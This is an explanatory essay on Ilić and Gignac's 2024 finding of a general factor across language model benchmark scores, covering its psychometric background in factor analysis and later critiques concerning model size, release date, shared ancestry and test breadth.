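# Ilić and Gignac's general factor across large language model abilities

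## How a general factor is found in test scores

Large language models are AI systems trained on text. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A single general factor, which they named artificial general ability (AGA), accounts for about 66% of the variance in scores across 591 models and 12 tests.

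Ilić and Gignac took their method from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what a general factor in human test scores means, and most arguments about the AI result have precedents in that debate.

### Spearman's school subjects

The observation goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904). Spearman collected examination results in four subjects and a ranking for musical talent at a preparatory school of 37 boys, and tested how finely the boys could tell two tones apart. The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.

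| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every number is positive. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests whose scores all correlate positively with one another. The numbers also decrease down each column almost without exception, with the subjects in the same order each time. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". This common function later became known as g, the general factor in human mental test scores.

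The positive manifold has held up very well since. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance that g accounts for at 40 to 50%. They compare language models with these figures.

### From correlations to a factor

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed scores by a few unobserved variables, the factors. The model is

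x = Lf + e

The basic factor model is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one test-taker's scores and f is the list of their standings on the factors. The scores are standardised so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across everyone who took it. L is the table of factor loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor, and it equals the correlation between them when the factors are uncorrelated and the scores are standardised. The remainder of each score, e, consists of measurement error and any skill that only that test draws on. The model assumes that these remainders don't correlate with the factors or with each other, so any correlation between two tests must come from the factors.

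With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have correlations of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor explains, so across the three tests the factor explains (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3, or about 65%, of the variance.

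An analyst sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. In the example, 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, and the square root gives the loading of 0.9. With three tests, a good fit is nearly automatic because there are three loadings to match three correlations. With four tests, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail. Under the model, any two columns of the correlation table should be proportional to each other. Spearman's data come fairly close to this. English correlates 1.16 times as strongly with classics as with French, and the ratio is 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music.

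The two human figures measure nearly the same thing, because a large general factor is mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation. If every test had a loading of 0.71, every correlation would be about 0.5 and the factor would explain about 50% of the variance.

### Choosing and checking a model

In exploratory factor analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the analyst uses the data to estimate how many factors there are. If there are two or more, the analyst can rotate them, like the axes of a graph, and get different loadings that reproduce the correlations equally well. Some rotations show a general factor, while others spread the same variance over several narrower ones.

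In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst uses a theory to specify in advance which tests load on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether this restricted model can reproduce the correlations. If the first model fails, a revised one is a weaker test of the theory because the analyst has used the same data to shape it.

The study relies on one aid to choosing the number of factors and four measures of fit:

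- Parallel analysis keeps only those factors that capture more variance than factors from random, uncorrelated data would. By a finding that Ilić and Gignac cite, it gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases.
- CFI, the comparative fit index, gives the model's improvement over a baseline in which no tests correlate; 1 is the best value.
- TLI, the Tucker–Lewis index, makes the same comparison with a heavier penalty for complicated models.
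- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, gives the misfit relative to the model's simplicity; 0 is the best value.
- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, gives the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies.

Ilić and Gignac count a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95, and an RMSEA and SRMR of at most 0.08, as acceptable.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is often used in place of factor analysis and gives similar-looking results. However, it finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance, without separating out measurement error or the skills peculiar to one test, so its percentages are higher. In the three-test example, the first principal component captures 76% of the variance, against 65% for the factor. Even if the three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would capture a third of the variance. In *The Rise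 and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) puts the human figure for a first principal component at 40 to 60%, so a PCA percentage for language models should be compared with that range, not the 40 to 50% for a factor.

### General and group factors

One factor is rarely enough to explain the correlations among a broad set of human tests. Spearman had already found that what two Latin exercises had in common correlated only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common. A single common function would have given a correlation of 1, so the exercises in each language also shared something specific to that language. A factor that only some of the tests share is called a group factor.

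The leading classification of human abilities, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, arranges them in three layers. Narrow abilities lie at the bottom, about 16 broad ones in the middle, and a general factor at the top. (Raymond Cattell and John Horn themselves rejected the top layer; it comes from John Carroll.) Ilić and Gignac chose tests to represent four of the broad abilities:

- fluid reasoning, the solving of unfamiliar problems by induction, deduction or analogy
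- quantitative knowledge, meaning knowledge of mathematical symbols, operations and procedures
- reading and writing
- domain-specific knowledge, such as law or medicine

Researchers usually combine a general factor and group factors in one of two kinds of model. In a higher-order model, the tests load on the group factors and the group factors load on the general factor, so the general factor affects the tests only through the group factors. Suppose a test loads 0.8 on a reading factor, which loads 0.9 on the general factor. The test's indirect loading on the general factor is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and its loading on the part of reading that is independent of the general factor is 0.35. The ratio of 0.72 to 0.35 must be the same for every test of reading.

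A bifactor model drops that restriction. Each test depends directly on the general factor, and some tests also depend on a group factor that is uncorrelated with the general factor. Because the bifactor model is more flexible, it fits any data at least as well as the corresponding higher-order model, so a better fit is only weak evidence that it describes the abilities more accurately.

Analysts often want to know how well a plain total score reflects the general factor. Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in a total score that is due to the general factor:

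ω_h = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)² / V

The λs are the loadings of the p tests on the general factor, and V is the variance of the total score. For standardised scores, V is the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, including the 1s on its diagonal. In the three-test example, the loadings add up to 2.4, which squared is 5.76, and V is 3 + 2 × (0.72 + 0.63 + 0.56) = 6.82. Omega hierarchical is therefore 0.84. This is well above the 65% of variance that the factor explains in the individual tests, because the parts of the scores it doesn't explain partly cancel out when the scores are added. More tests raise omega hierarchical further. Twelve tests with loadings of 0.8 and no group factors would give 0.96, although the factor would explain only 64% of their individual variance. For human test batteries, Ilić and Gignac report typical values in the mid to high 0.80s.

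### Three causes, one pattern

These numbers don't show what causes the correlations. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, Han van der Maas, Conor Dolan and colleagues (2006) distinguish psychometric g, a summary of the positive manifold, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain it. They regard psychometric g as well established and psychological g as much more controversial. Krakauer makes the same distinction for language models, where shared architecture and shared training text are both possible causes of the correlations.

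Spearman attributed the correlations to a single underlying capacity, which he later likened to mental energy. People differ in how much of it they have, and every test draws on it to some degree, so scores on different tests correlate. Many later proposals also name a single cause, such as processing speed, working memory or some property of the brain, but none is generally accepted.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to show that Spearman's evidence did not require a general factor. Each die stood for an element of ability, and a test score was the sum of the dice belonging to that test. Tests correlate when they share dice. For example, a test with 20 dice and another with 21 that share 5 dice should have a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson designed ten tests using 145 dice, of which 109 belonged to only one test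 and none belonged to more than five. With students' help, he threw the full set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, though Thomson had built them without one. He calculated that distinguishing this arrangement from one with a true general factor would take more than a thousand subjects.

Thomson granted that he had not arranged the overlaps at random, and he left open whether general ability exists. His later theory, which needed no special arrangement, held that the mind has many small, independent elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If one test uses a share p of the bonds and another a share q, their expected correlation is √(pq). Tests that use 81%, 64% and 49% of the bonds should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as in the one-factor example.

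Gavan Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that the bonds model only divides general ability into pieces, since any bond can in principle help with any test. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model does away with general ability, but a weaker one to the point about inference, because the bonds vary independently from person to person and still produce the same correlations. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise. They pointed out that some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly though the two tasks ought to share many bonds, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, nonetheless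 agree with Thomson that the data never required Spearman's interpretation.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different cause, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Their equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit each other. Each ability i grows until it settles at

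xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level that ability would reach alone, the sum runs over the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help from ability j. In the main simulation there were 16 abilities and 1,000 simulated people, the K values were uncorrelated, and every M was 0.05. Solving the equations for these values makes each ability proportional to its own K plus a fifth of the total of all 16 Ks. The total is common to all of a person's abilities, and it produces correlations of about 0.51. The simulation gave correlations close to 0.5 as well, and a one-factor model fitted the scores. So it did in a comparison run with no mutual help and K values that correlated at 0.5, which is Spearman's explanation in miniature.

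In the mutualism model, two people can reach the same high scores for different reasons, one because of an unusually high limit on memory and the other because of a high limit on language. The model therefore gives no single quantity to look for in the brain. When van der Maas and colleagues made abilities boost each other's growth more strongly within four groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), four group factors appeared with a general factor above them, which is the layered structure of CHC theory.

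To choose between these explanations, researchers need more than one table of correlations. They could, for example, measure the same people over time. In the mutualism model, early scores predict final ones poorly because the final level of each ability does not depend on its starting level. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a classic 1949 study that followed children to age 18 and found essentially no correlation between their scores at that age and their scores in the first three years of life.

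## The 2024 study, from leaderboard data to general factor

### The 2023 preprint

The study grew out of a 2023 preprint by Ilić alone, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*. Ilić used scores from two public leaderboards, which rank AI models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). One was the Open LLM Leaderboard of the AI company Hugging Face, with 1,232 models ranging from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The other leaderboard ranked 88 models on GLUE, a set of ten tasks in understanding English.

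The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied 60 tests, including 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that runs from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Nearly all the questions had four options, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right. Ilić kept only the tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. The preprint's text gives the number of remaining tests as 22, but its table of loadings lists 23.

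In both data sets the average correlation between tests was 0.84, and one factor explained 85% of the variance. Parallel analysis suggested two factors in the larger set. The second correlated at 0.80 with the first and was the main influence on only one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ilić thought the second factor was unlikely to replicate and kept a single factor.

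The choice of tests mattered more. With the hard tests left in, the analysis gave three correlated factors. Ilić attributed these to random guessing because they made no theoretical sense. But Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had also found three factors, in 29 models and a broader set of 27 tasks, and theirs could plausibly be read as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation in their data was 0.56.

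Ilić also randomly drew two separate sets of ten tests, 100 times. The general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average, so the choice of MMLU subjects hardly affects the factor. This is weak evidence about other kinds of tests, because nearly all of the tests came from MMLU. Ilić acknowledged that the tests might be too similar to reveal a layered structure.

Gignac, who had published many factor analyses of human intelligence tests, joined Ilić for the 2024 paper. They removed models that were too similar to others, chose tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory, and specified a factor model in advance. They replaced the preprint's term "general intelligence" with "artificial general ability".

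### From 3,862 models to 591

The new data again came from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which by then had 3,862 usable models. Many models on such a list are fine-tuned versions of others, made by training an existing model further. In the 2023 preprint, four of 25 randomly chosen models had "Llama", the name of a Meta model family, in their names.

Near-copies are a problem because factor analysis treats every model as a separate case. Suppose a data set held 50 copies of one strong model and 50 of one weak model. All the tests on which the strong model did better would correlate almost perfectly with one another, and the sample would appear to contain 100 distinct models when it really contained two.

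Ilić and Gignac used three procedures to thin out the list, which left samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models:

- DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, starts from a case that has enough neighbours within a chosen distance, adds those neighbours, then adds the neighbours of any that are equally crowded. Isolated cases stay outside the clusters. Analysts can use it to find groups of near-identical cases.
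- The authors judged from the models' names which ones were variants of the same model.
- An edit-distance rule made the comparison of names mechanical. Edit distance is the smallest number of single characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another.

Model names don't always show how closely two models are related. The names pythia-1b-deduped and pythia-410m-deduped, both in the 2023 list, are only three edits apart, but the first model has more than twice as many parameters as the second. Vicuna models are fine-tuned Llama models, but comparing the two names would not reveal this.

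Ilić and Gignac expected the objection that their models were still too similar. They replied that the strictest rule had removed 85% of the models, and that even models with the same architecture and size can differ in how long they trained, how they split text into units, and which optimisation algorithm set their parameters. They consider the 591 models to be essentially the relatively unique ones available in the first half of 2024. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of counting copies, but models may still have similar scores because they share an ancestor or much of their training text. Studies with explicit controls would be needed to test that.

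### Twelve tests for four abilities

Several of the 12 tests combined questions from more than one MMLU subject. The questions vary a lot in difficulty. One in elementary mathematics gives a city's population as 145,826 and asks for the value of the digit 5.

Fluid reasoning had the weakest coverage of the four abilities. Two of its tests were mainly mathematical, and none used figural matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing. Psychologists regard these as among the best measures of fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac call their selection "at best, acceptable". They point out that good verbal tests exist, with items such as completing "lawyer is to client as doctor is to" or giving the next letter after A, C, E, G. The Hugging Face database had no such tests, and none of visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed, which are all broad abilities in CHC theory.

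Three features of the tests could affect the correlations.

Ilić and Gignac dropped items that did not correlate positively with the total score on their own test. Makers of human tests do this too, because an item that better test-takers get wrong more often is usually faulty. Dropping these items makes each test more consistent, which tends to raise its correlations with other tests. It could not produce a positive manifold by itself, because each item was compared only with its own test and not with the other eleven.

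The overlap between composites is harder to defend. Several of them included the same MMLU subtest, elementary mathematics, so part of the correlation between them comes from shared answers. As with Thomson's dice, this effect can be large. If two composites each average two unrelated subtests of equal variance, and have one subtest in common, they should correlate at 0.5 with no general ability involved. The real subtests were substantially correlated, so the overlap raised the correlations between composites by much less than that, but it did raise them somewhat.

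Finally, the knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, about as highly as one would expect from two versions of the same test, so the 12 tests provide fewer than 12 separate pieces of evidence. But these correlations raise the average only slightly. The 12 tests form 66 pairs, and removing six with a correlation of 0.985 would lower the average from 0.73 to 0.70.

### Fitting the factor model

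All 66 correlations were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. This is the firmest result in the paper because it doesn't depend on the choice of factor model. With correlations this high, almost any factor model would include a large general factor.

The planned model had a factor for each of the four abilities. It failed because some estimated residual variances were negative. A negative residual variance would mean that the factors explain more than 100% of a test's variance, which is impossible.

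Nearly duplicate tests can easily lead to such estimates. If one test correlates at 0.99 and 0.98 with two others, which correlate at 0.96 with each other, a one-factor model gives it a squared loading of 0.99 × 0.98/0.96 = 1.01 and therefore a residual variance of −0.01.

Ilić and Gignac then used exploratory methods. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.814 and a two-factor model 0.870, both well below the 0.95 they required. A general factor could account for most of the shared variance, but some tests shared additional variance that it could not explain.

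The model they finally accepted was a bifactor model. All 12 tests loaded on the general factor, and the tests of knowledge and of reading and writing also loaded on one group factor. The model included three correlated residuals as well, which means that three pairs of tests could have something in common that neither factor covered. Its fit was much better:

| Measure | Result | Authors' limit |
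|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | at least 0.95 |
| TLI | 0.977 | at least 0.95 |
| RMSEA | 0.089 | at most 0.08 |
| SRMR | 0.025 | at most 0.08 |

The RMSEA is slightly above the limit Ilić and Gignac had set, but the SRMR indicates that the model reproduces the correlations closely. The more serious weakness is that they arrived at this model after seeing how the others had failed. The group factor and the three correlated residuals fit these 591 language models partly because Ilić and Gignac chose them to. A proper confirmation would apply the same model, unchanged, to a new set of language models.

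A good fit also doesn't show how the scores came about. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* that the bifactor model fits human data better than the higher-order model in more than 90% of direct comparisons. To find out why, they simulated 1,000 data sets from each of three models: a bifactor model, a higher-order model, and a network in which the abilities affect one another directly, as in mutualism. They took the values from a standard intelligence test for adults and fitted all three models to every data set. The network simulations matched the pattern in real human data, including the bifactor model's better fit than the higher-order model, but the bifactor simulations did not. Kan and colleagues regard the general factor as only a useful summary when a network produced the scores, and Ilić and Gignac's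 bifactor model can be read the same way.

### The general factor and the group factor

The 12 tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. Their squared loadings add up to 7.87, so the factor explains 7.87/12, or 65.6%, of the variance.

Part of the drop from the preprint's 85% arises because the preprint used a single factor to account for everything the tests shared, whereas the 2024 study attributed some of it to a group factor. The average correlations are easier to compare, and they fell from 0.84 to 0.73. The 2024 study used a different set of both models and tests, so it's unclear from the two studies which change was responsible.

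| | 2023, Open LLM Leaderboard | 2023, GLUE | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,232 | 88 | 591 |
| Tests | 22 or 23 | 10 | 12 |
| Average correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained by the general factor | 85% | 85% | 66% |

Ilić and Gignac had expected four group factors and found one. They argue that reading and knowledge merged much as they do in people, since understanding a text takes vocabulary and background information. Schipolowski and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.91 between the two abilities in a sample of 6,701 schoolchildren. Ilić and Gignac are more cautious about the absence of a separate factor for fluid reasoning. Some psychologists hold that fluid reasoning and g are practically the same in humans, which would explain the absence, but Ilić and Gignac think their tests of fluid reasoning were too weak to support that conclusion here.

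A mathematics composite that included algebra and statistics had the highest loading on AGA. Gignac's earlier work on human test batteries also found that arithmetic was among the strongest indicators of g. Ilić and Gignac suggest that doing well in mathematics requires precision, the ability to correct errors over several steps, and skill with symbols, and that these also help with many other tasks.

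College mathematics had one of the lowest loadings in the 2023 preprint, at 0.74, compared with 0.98 for marketing. The average score in college mathematics was 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the difference between models was due to luck. A loading therefore depends on both what a test measures and how hard it is for the models in the sample.

### A check on omega hierarchical

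Ilić and Gignac report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which is higher than the mid to high 0.80s reported for human test batteries. Their other published figures are inconsistent with this value.

The squared sum of the 12 loadings can't be larger than 12 times the sum of their squares, so it is at most 12 × 7.87 = 94.4. The 66 published correlations add up to 48.03, which makes the variance of the total score 12 + 2 × 48.03 = 108.1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an upper limit:

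ω_h ≤ 94.4 / 108.1 = 0.87

The true value must be close to this maximum, because the reported average loading of 0.81 also gives 0.87. A value of 0.94 would require an average loading of 0.84.

Calculating the variance of the total from the model-implied correlations instead of the observed ones would not close the gap. Given an SRMR of 0.025, the variance could not fall much below 104.5 even if every discrepancy went in the same direction, and omega hierarchical would still be only about 0.90. Ilić and Gignac have made their data and scripts public, so others can trace the difference.

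A value of 0.87 changes the comparison with humans, because it means that a total score over these 12 tests reflects the general factor about as well as a total score on a human test battery does. The general factor explains more of the variance in each individual test than it does in humans, but the group factor and the correlated residuals offset this in the total. If the general factor were the only source of correlation, the variance of the total would be 98.6. Correlations that the general factor doesn't explain add another 9.5.

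### Model size

Ilić and Gignac had predicted that larger models would have more general ability. The correlation between parameter count and AGA was 0.54. The Spearman rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models on each measure, was 0.62. A correlation of 0.54 means that parameter count accounts for 29% of the variance in AGA, though the figure in the paper's discussion is approximately 25%.

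The relationship was curved, so a rank correlation suits it better than an ordinary one. AGA rose steeply with size between about 100 million and 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Ilić and Gignac connect this pattern with Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who showed that additional computing power is best used to increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Adding parameters without adding text should therefore bring smaller gains.

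There was also a correlation with size in the 2023 preprint, with a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.49. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so the association was probably at least as strong in 2023 as in 2024.

Ilić and Gignac could examine only size as a predictor. They lacked information for enough of the models on the amount and quality of training data, the architecture and the fine-tuning, all of which could affect AGA. Some of these factors also tend to vary with size, so the 0.54 doesn't isolate the effect of adding parameters.

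The group factor for knowledge and reading correlated only 0.11 with model size, and essentially not at all among the larger models. This factor is independent of AGA, so it reflects only how much better or worse a model does on knowledge and reading than its AGA would predict. Large models can still know much more than small ones, because most of their advantage in knowledge is captured by AGA.

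## Whether the factor survives other models, other tests and controls

Samples of language models mix small models with others more than a hundred times larger, and old models with new ones, and many of the models descend from the same few originals. This can inflate the correlations between tests. If psychologists pooled the scores of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, every test would correlate strongly with every other, because older children do better at nearly everything, so they compare children with others of the same age. Ilić and Gignac thinned out the near-copies but did not adjust their correlations for size or release date.

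### Model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AGA is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". Kearns used a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with newer models and different tests, and took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models had done no better than the average human. The tasks include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as they change places.

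The positive manifold appeared again, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 and a range from 0.11 to 0.93. To control for model size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve for each task that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. So size accounts for some, but not most, of the correlation, and 0.48 is about the average correlation between human tests.

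Ilić and Gignac's figures point the same way. Two tests with their average loading of 0.81 should correlate at 0.81² = 0.656. AGA correlates 0.54 with parameter count, so if size affects the tests only through AGA, each test should correlate 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.437 with size. With size held constant, the correlation between the two tests is

(0.656 − 0.437²) / (1 − 0.437²) = 0.57

Using the rank correlation of 0.62 instead gives 0.54. Size would have to correlate with AGA at about 0.86 for the control to halve the original correlation.

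Kearns's case rests mainly on a comparison of factor models, each with five factors, the number that parallel analysis suggested for these tasks. In an ordinary linear model, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, the variance that the five factors explain together. Fifteen of the 19 tasks loaded most strongly on this factor, and the logarithm of language model size predicted 47% of the variance in it. Kearns then let size influence every factor and transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and performance. The dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concluded that it had been illusory.

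However, Kearns also fitted a model with the transformed scores and no size term, and the dominant factor had already broken up there:

| Scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | No | 72% | 16% | Under 12% |
| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Adding size changed almost nothing, so the transformation is the more likely cause. It stretches differences near the top and bottom of each task's range. Scores near the bottom are close to what a model would get by guessing, so the transformation may have magnified differences due to luck and weakened the correlations between tasks. Kearns doesn't report factor shares for an analysis that includes size but uses untransformed scores, which would have isolated the effect of size.

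Rotation is another possible reason. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate but does not name the rotation. Such rotations are usually designed to produce factors that load highly on a few tests and weakly on the rest, so they tend to divide a general factor among several correlated ones. The three medium-sized factors could therefore describe the same correlations, with a general factor above them. The correlations between the three factors would help to settle this, but Kearns does not report them.

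The model that included size did better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity (218,743 against 222,038, where lower is better). This confirms that size helps to predict scores, as Ilić and Gignac had also found, but it doesn't show that the general factor is only size.

One of Kearns's experiments suggests that the general factor reflects more than model size. The experiment left out each task in turn and tried to predict the top fifth of scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for principal components of the other 18 tasks and 1.16 for Kearns's factors. Size alone did worst on all 19 tasks. If general performance were only a stand-in for size, size should have predicted the missing task about as well as the other tasks did. But the comparison isn't a pure test of the general factor, because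 the better predictions used five dimensions rather than one.

It's also unclear why a factor would be illusory just because size causes it. Parameter count is a design choice, not an ability. If adding parameters makes models better at everything, they gain general ability, and size partly explains that gain.

### Release date

Krakauer studied a very different sample, consisting of major releases from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nineteen models had scores on all five chosen benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component captured 90% of the variance.

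To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. Release date accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the remaining variance, well above the 40 to 60% typical in human data.

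Krakauer also analysed two successive periods separately. The first component captured 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies taking different technical paths, and argues that a time trend can't explain it because each period was short. But the first period lasted 13 months, about twice as long as the second, so progress over time could have raised the 92% somewhat. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As scores approach the maximum, models differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers correlations.

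The samples are so small that the fall may be due to chance. A first component that explains 77% of the variance in five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.71 between them. With seven models, a single correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95.

After September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, the first component captured only 64% of the variance on four of the benchmarks. Krakauer sees a possible second dimension that separates these models from those that rely more on recall. The 64% figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis. In each of the seven analyses with enough models, only the first component passed this test.

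Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between skills is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five residual scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed clearly positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), are more informative and suggest small group factors beneath the general one.

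### Shared ancestry

Models fine-tuned from the same base model share many of its strengths and weaknesses. Merged models, which combine the parameters of existing models, also share many of the strengths and weaknesses of those models. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard Kearns used had only 64 architectures between them.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household. If n cases fall into groups of m, and members of a group correlate at ρ, the sample is worth roughly

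n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Suppose that Ilić and Gignac's 591 models came in families of ten and that scores within a family correlated at 0.8. They would be worth about 72 independent models. The formula is for averages and applies only loosely to correlations, but it shows how far a sample can shrink.

This kind of shrinkage makes the estimates less certain but doesn't necessarily make them too high. Even with 72 independent models, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.82, so the positive manifold is fairly safe. The smaller features of the 2024 model, such as its group factor and its three correlated residuals, are much less secure, because quirks in one popular base model could produce them.

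Ilić and Gignac's three samples partly address this problem, because a factor that depended on near-copies should weaken as the rules for removing them become stricter. But two models with a common ancestor could both remain under the strictest rule if their names differed enough. A better test would keep one model per base, or separate the differences between bases from the differences among each base's descendants. Krakauer's sample comes closer to this because it consists of the companies' own major releases, but it has only 19 models and still includes successive models from the same company.

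### Abilities that every model has or lacks

The correlations reflect only differences between models, so training text that every model has seen, which Krakauer lists as one possible cause, can't produce them by itself. But that shared text could determine which skills improve together as models learn more from it.

The ADeLe Team, a research group that includes the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, objects to factor analysis because of this property of correlations. If all the models in a sample have an ability to the same degree, or all lack it, the ability explains none of the variance in their scores, so no factor will represent it. This matters less in psychology because the abilities of human populations change slowly. Language models change so quickly that an ability can be absent from one generation, vary among models in the next and be universal in the one after that.

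The size of a general factor depends on how much the sampled models differ in general ability. If tests load 0.81 on a general factor, the factor explains 66% of their variance. If the sample is then limited to models with half the spread on that factor, and everything else stays the same, the loadings fall to 0.57 and the factor explains 32%, even though the models work as they did before. A figure such as 66% therefore describes a particular set of models, and would be different for a set of only the best ones.

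The ADeLe Team also objects that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three underlying abilities while calling their performance "jagged", or excellent on some tasks and poor on others that seem easier. But the number of factors is how many ways models differ from one another, not how many abilities they have. Standardising the scores removes each test's average, so if every model were good at law and bad at puzzles, their profiles would be jagged, but one factor could still account for all the differences between them.

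The team instead defines abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) uses 18, including reasoning, comprehension, attention and knowledge of different sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a scale that rates how much of it a question demands. A model's success rate at each level of demand then gives its ability profile, which doesn't depend on the other models in the sample.

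The profiles of 15 models across 18 abilities predicted which questions each model would answer correctly. For kinds of task that the prediction method had not seen, its accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The profiles are therefore useful, but this doesn't count against a general factor, because models with a high level of one ability may also have high levels of the others. A factor analysis of the profiles could test this. The 18 abilities also have no special status as the true components of a model's performance. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of abilities mattered little as long as researchers checked how well it predicted results.

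### Broader sets of tests

The team also objects that the tests have been too narrow. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found their three factors using a broader set of tasks, including summarising news articles, answering questions about stories, solving mathematical problems and predicting the next word of a text.

Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. The comprehension factor correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and language modelling and reasoning correlated 0.22. Correlated factors are compatible with a general factor above them, and the method for three tests gives their loadings on it. For comprehension, the squared loading is 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22 = 0.997, so the loading is almost exactly 1. The loadings for language modelling and reasoning are 0.43 and 0.51. On these figures, the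 general factor would be almost identical to comprehension and would explain just under half of the variance in the three factors.

These numbers are very rough because they come from only 29 language models, 17 of them from OpenAI or Cohere, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70. Three loadings can also reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the calculation shows only that a general factor is possible.

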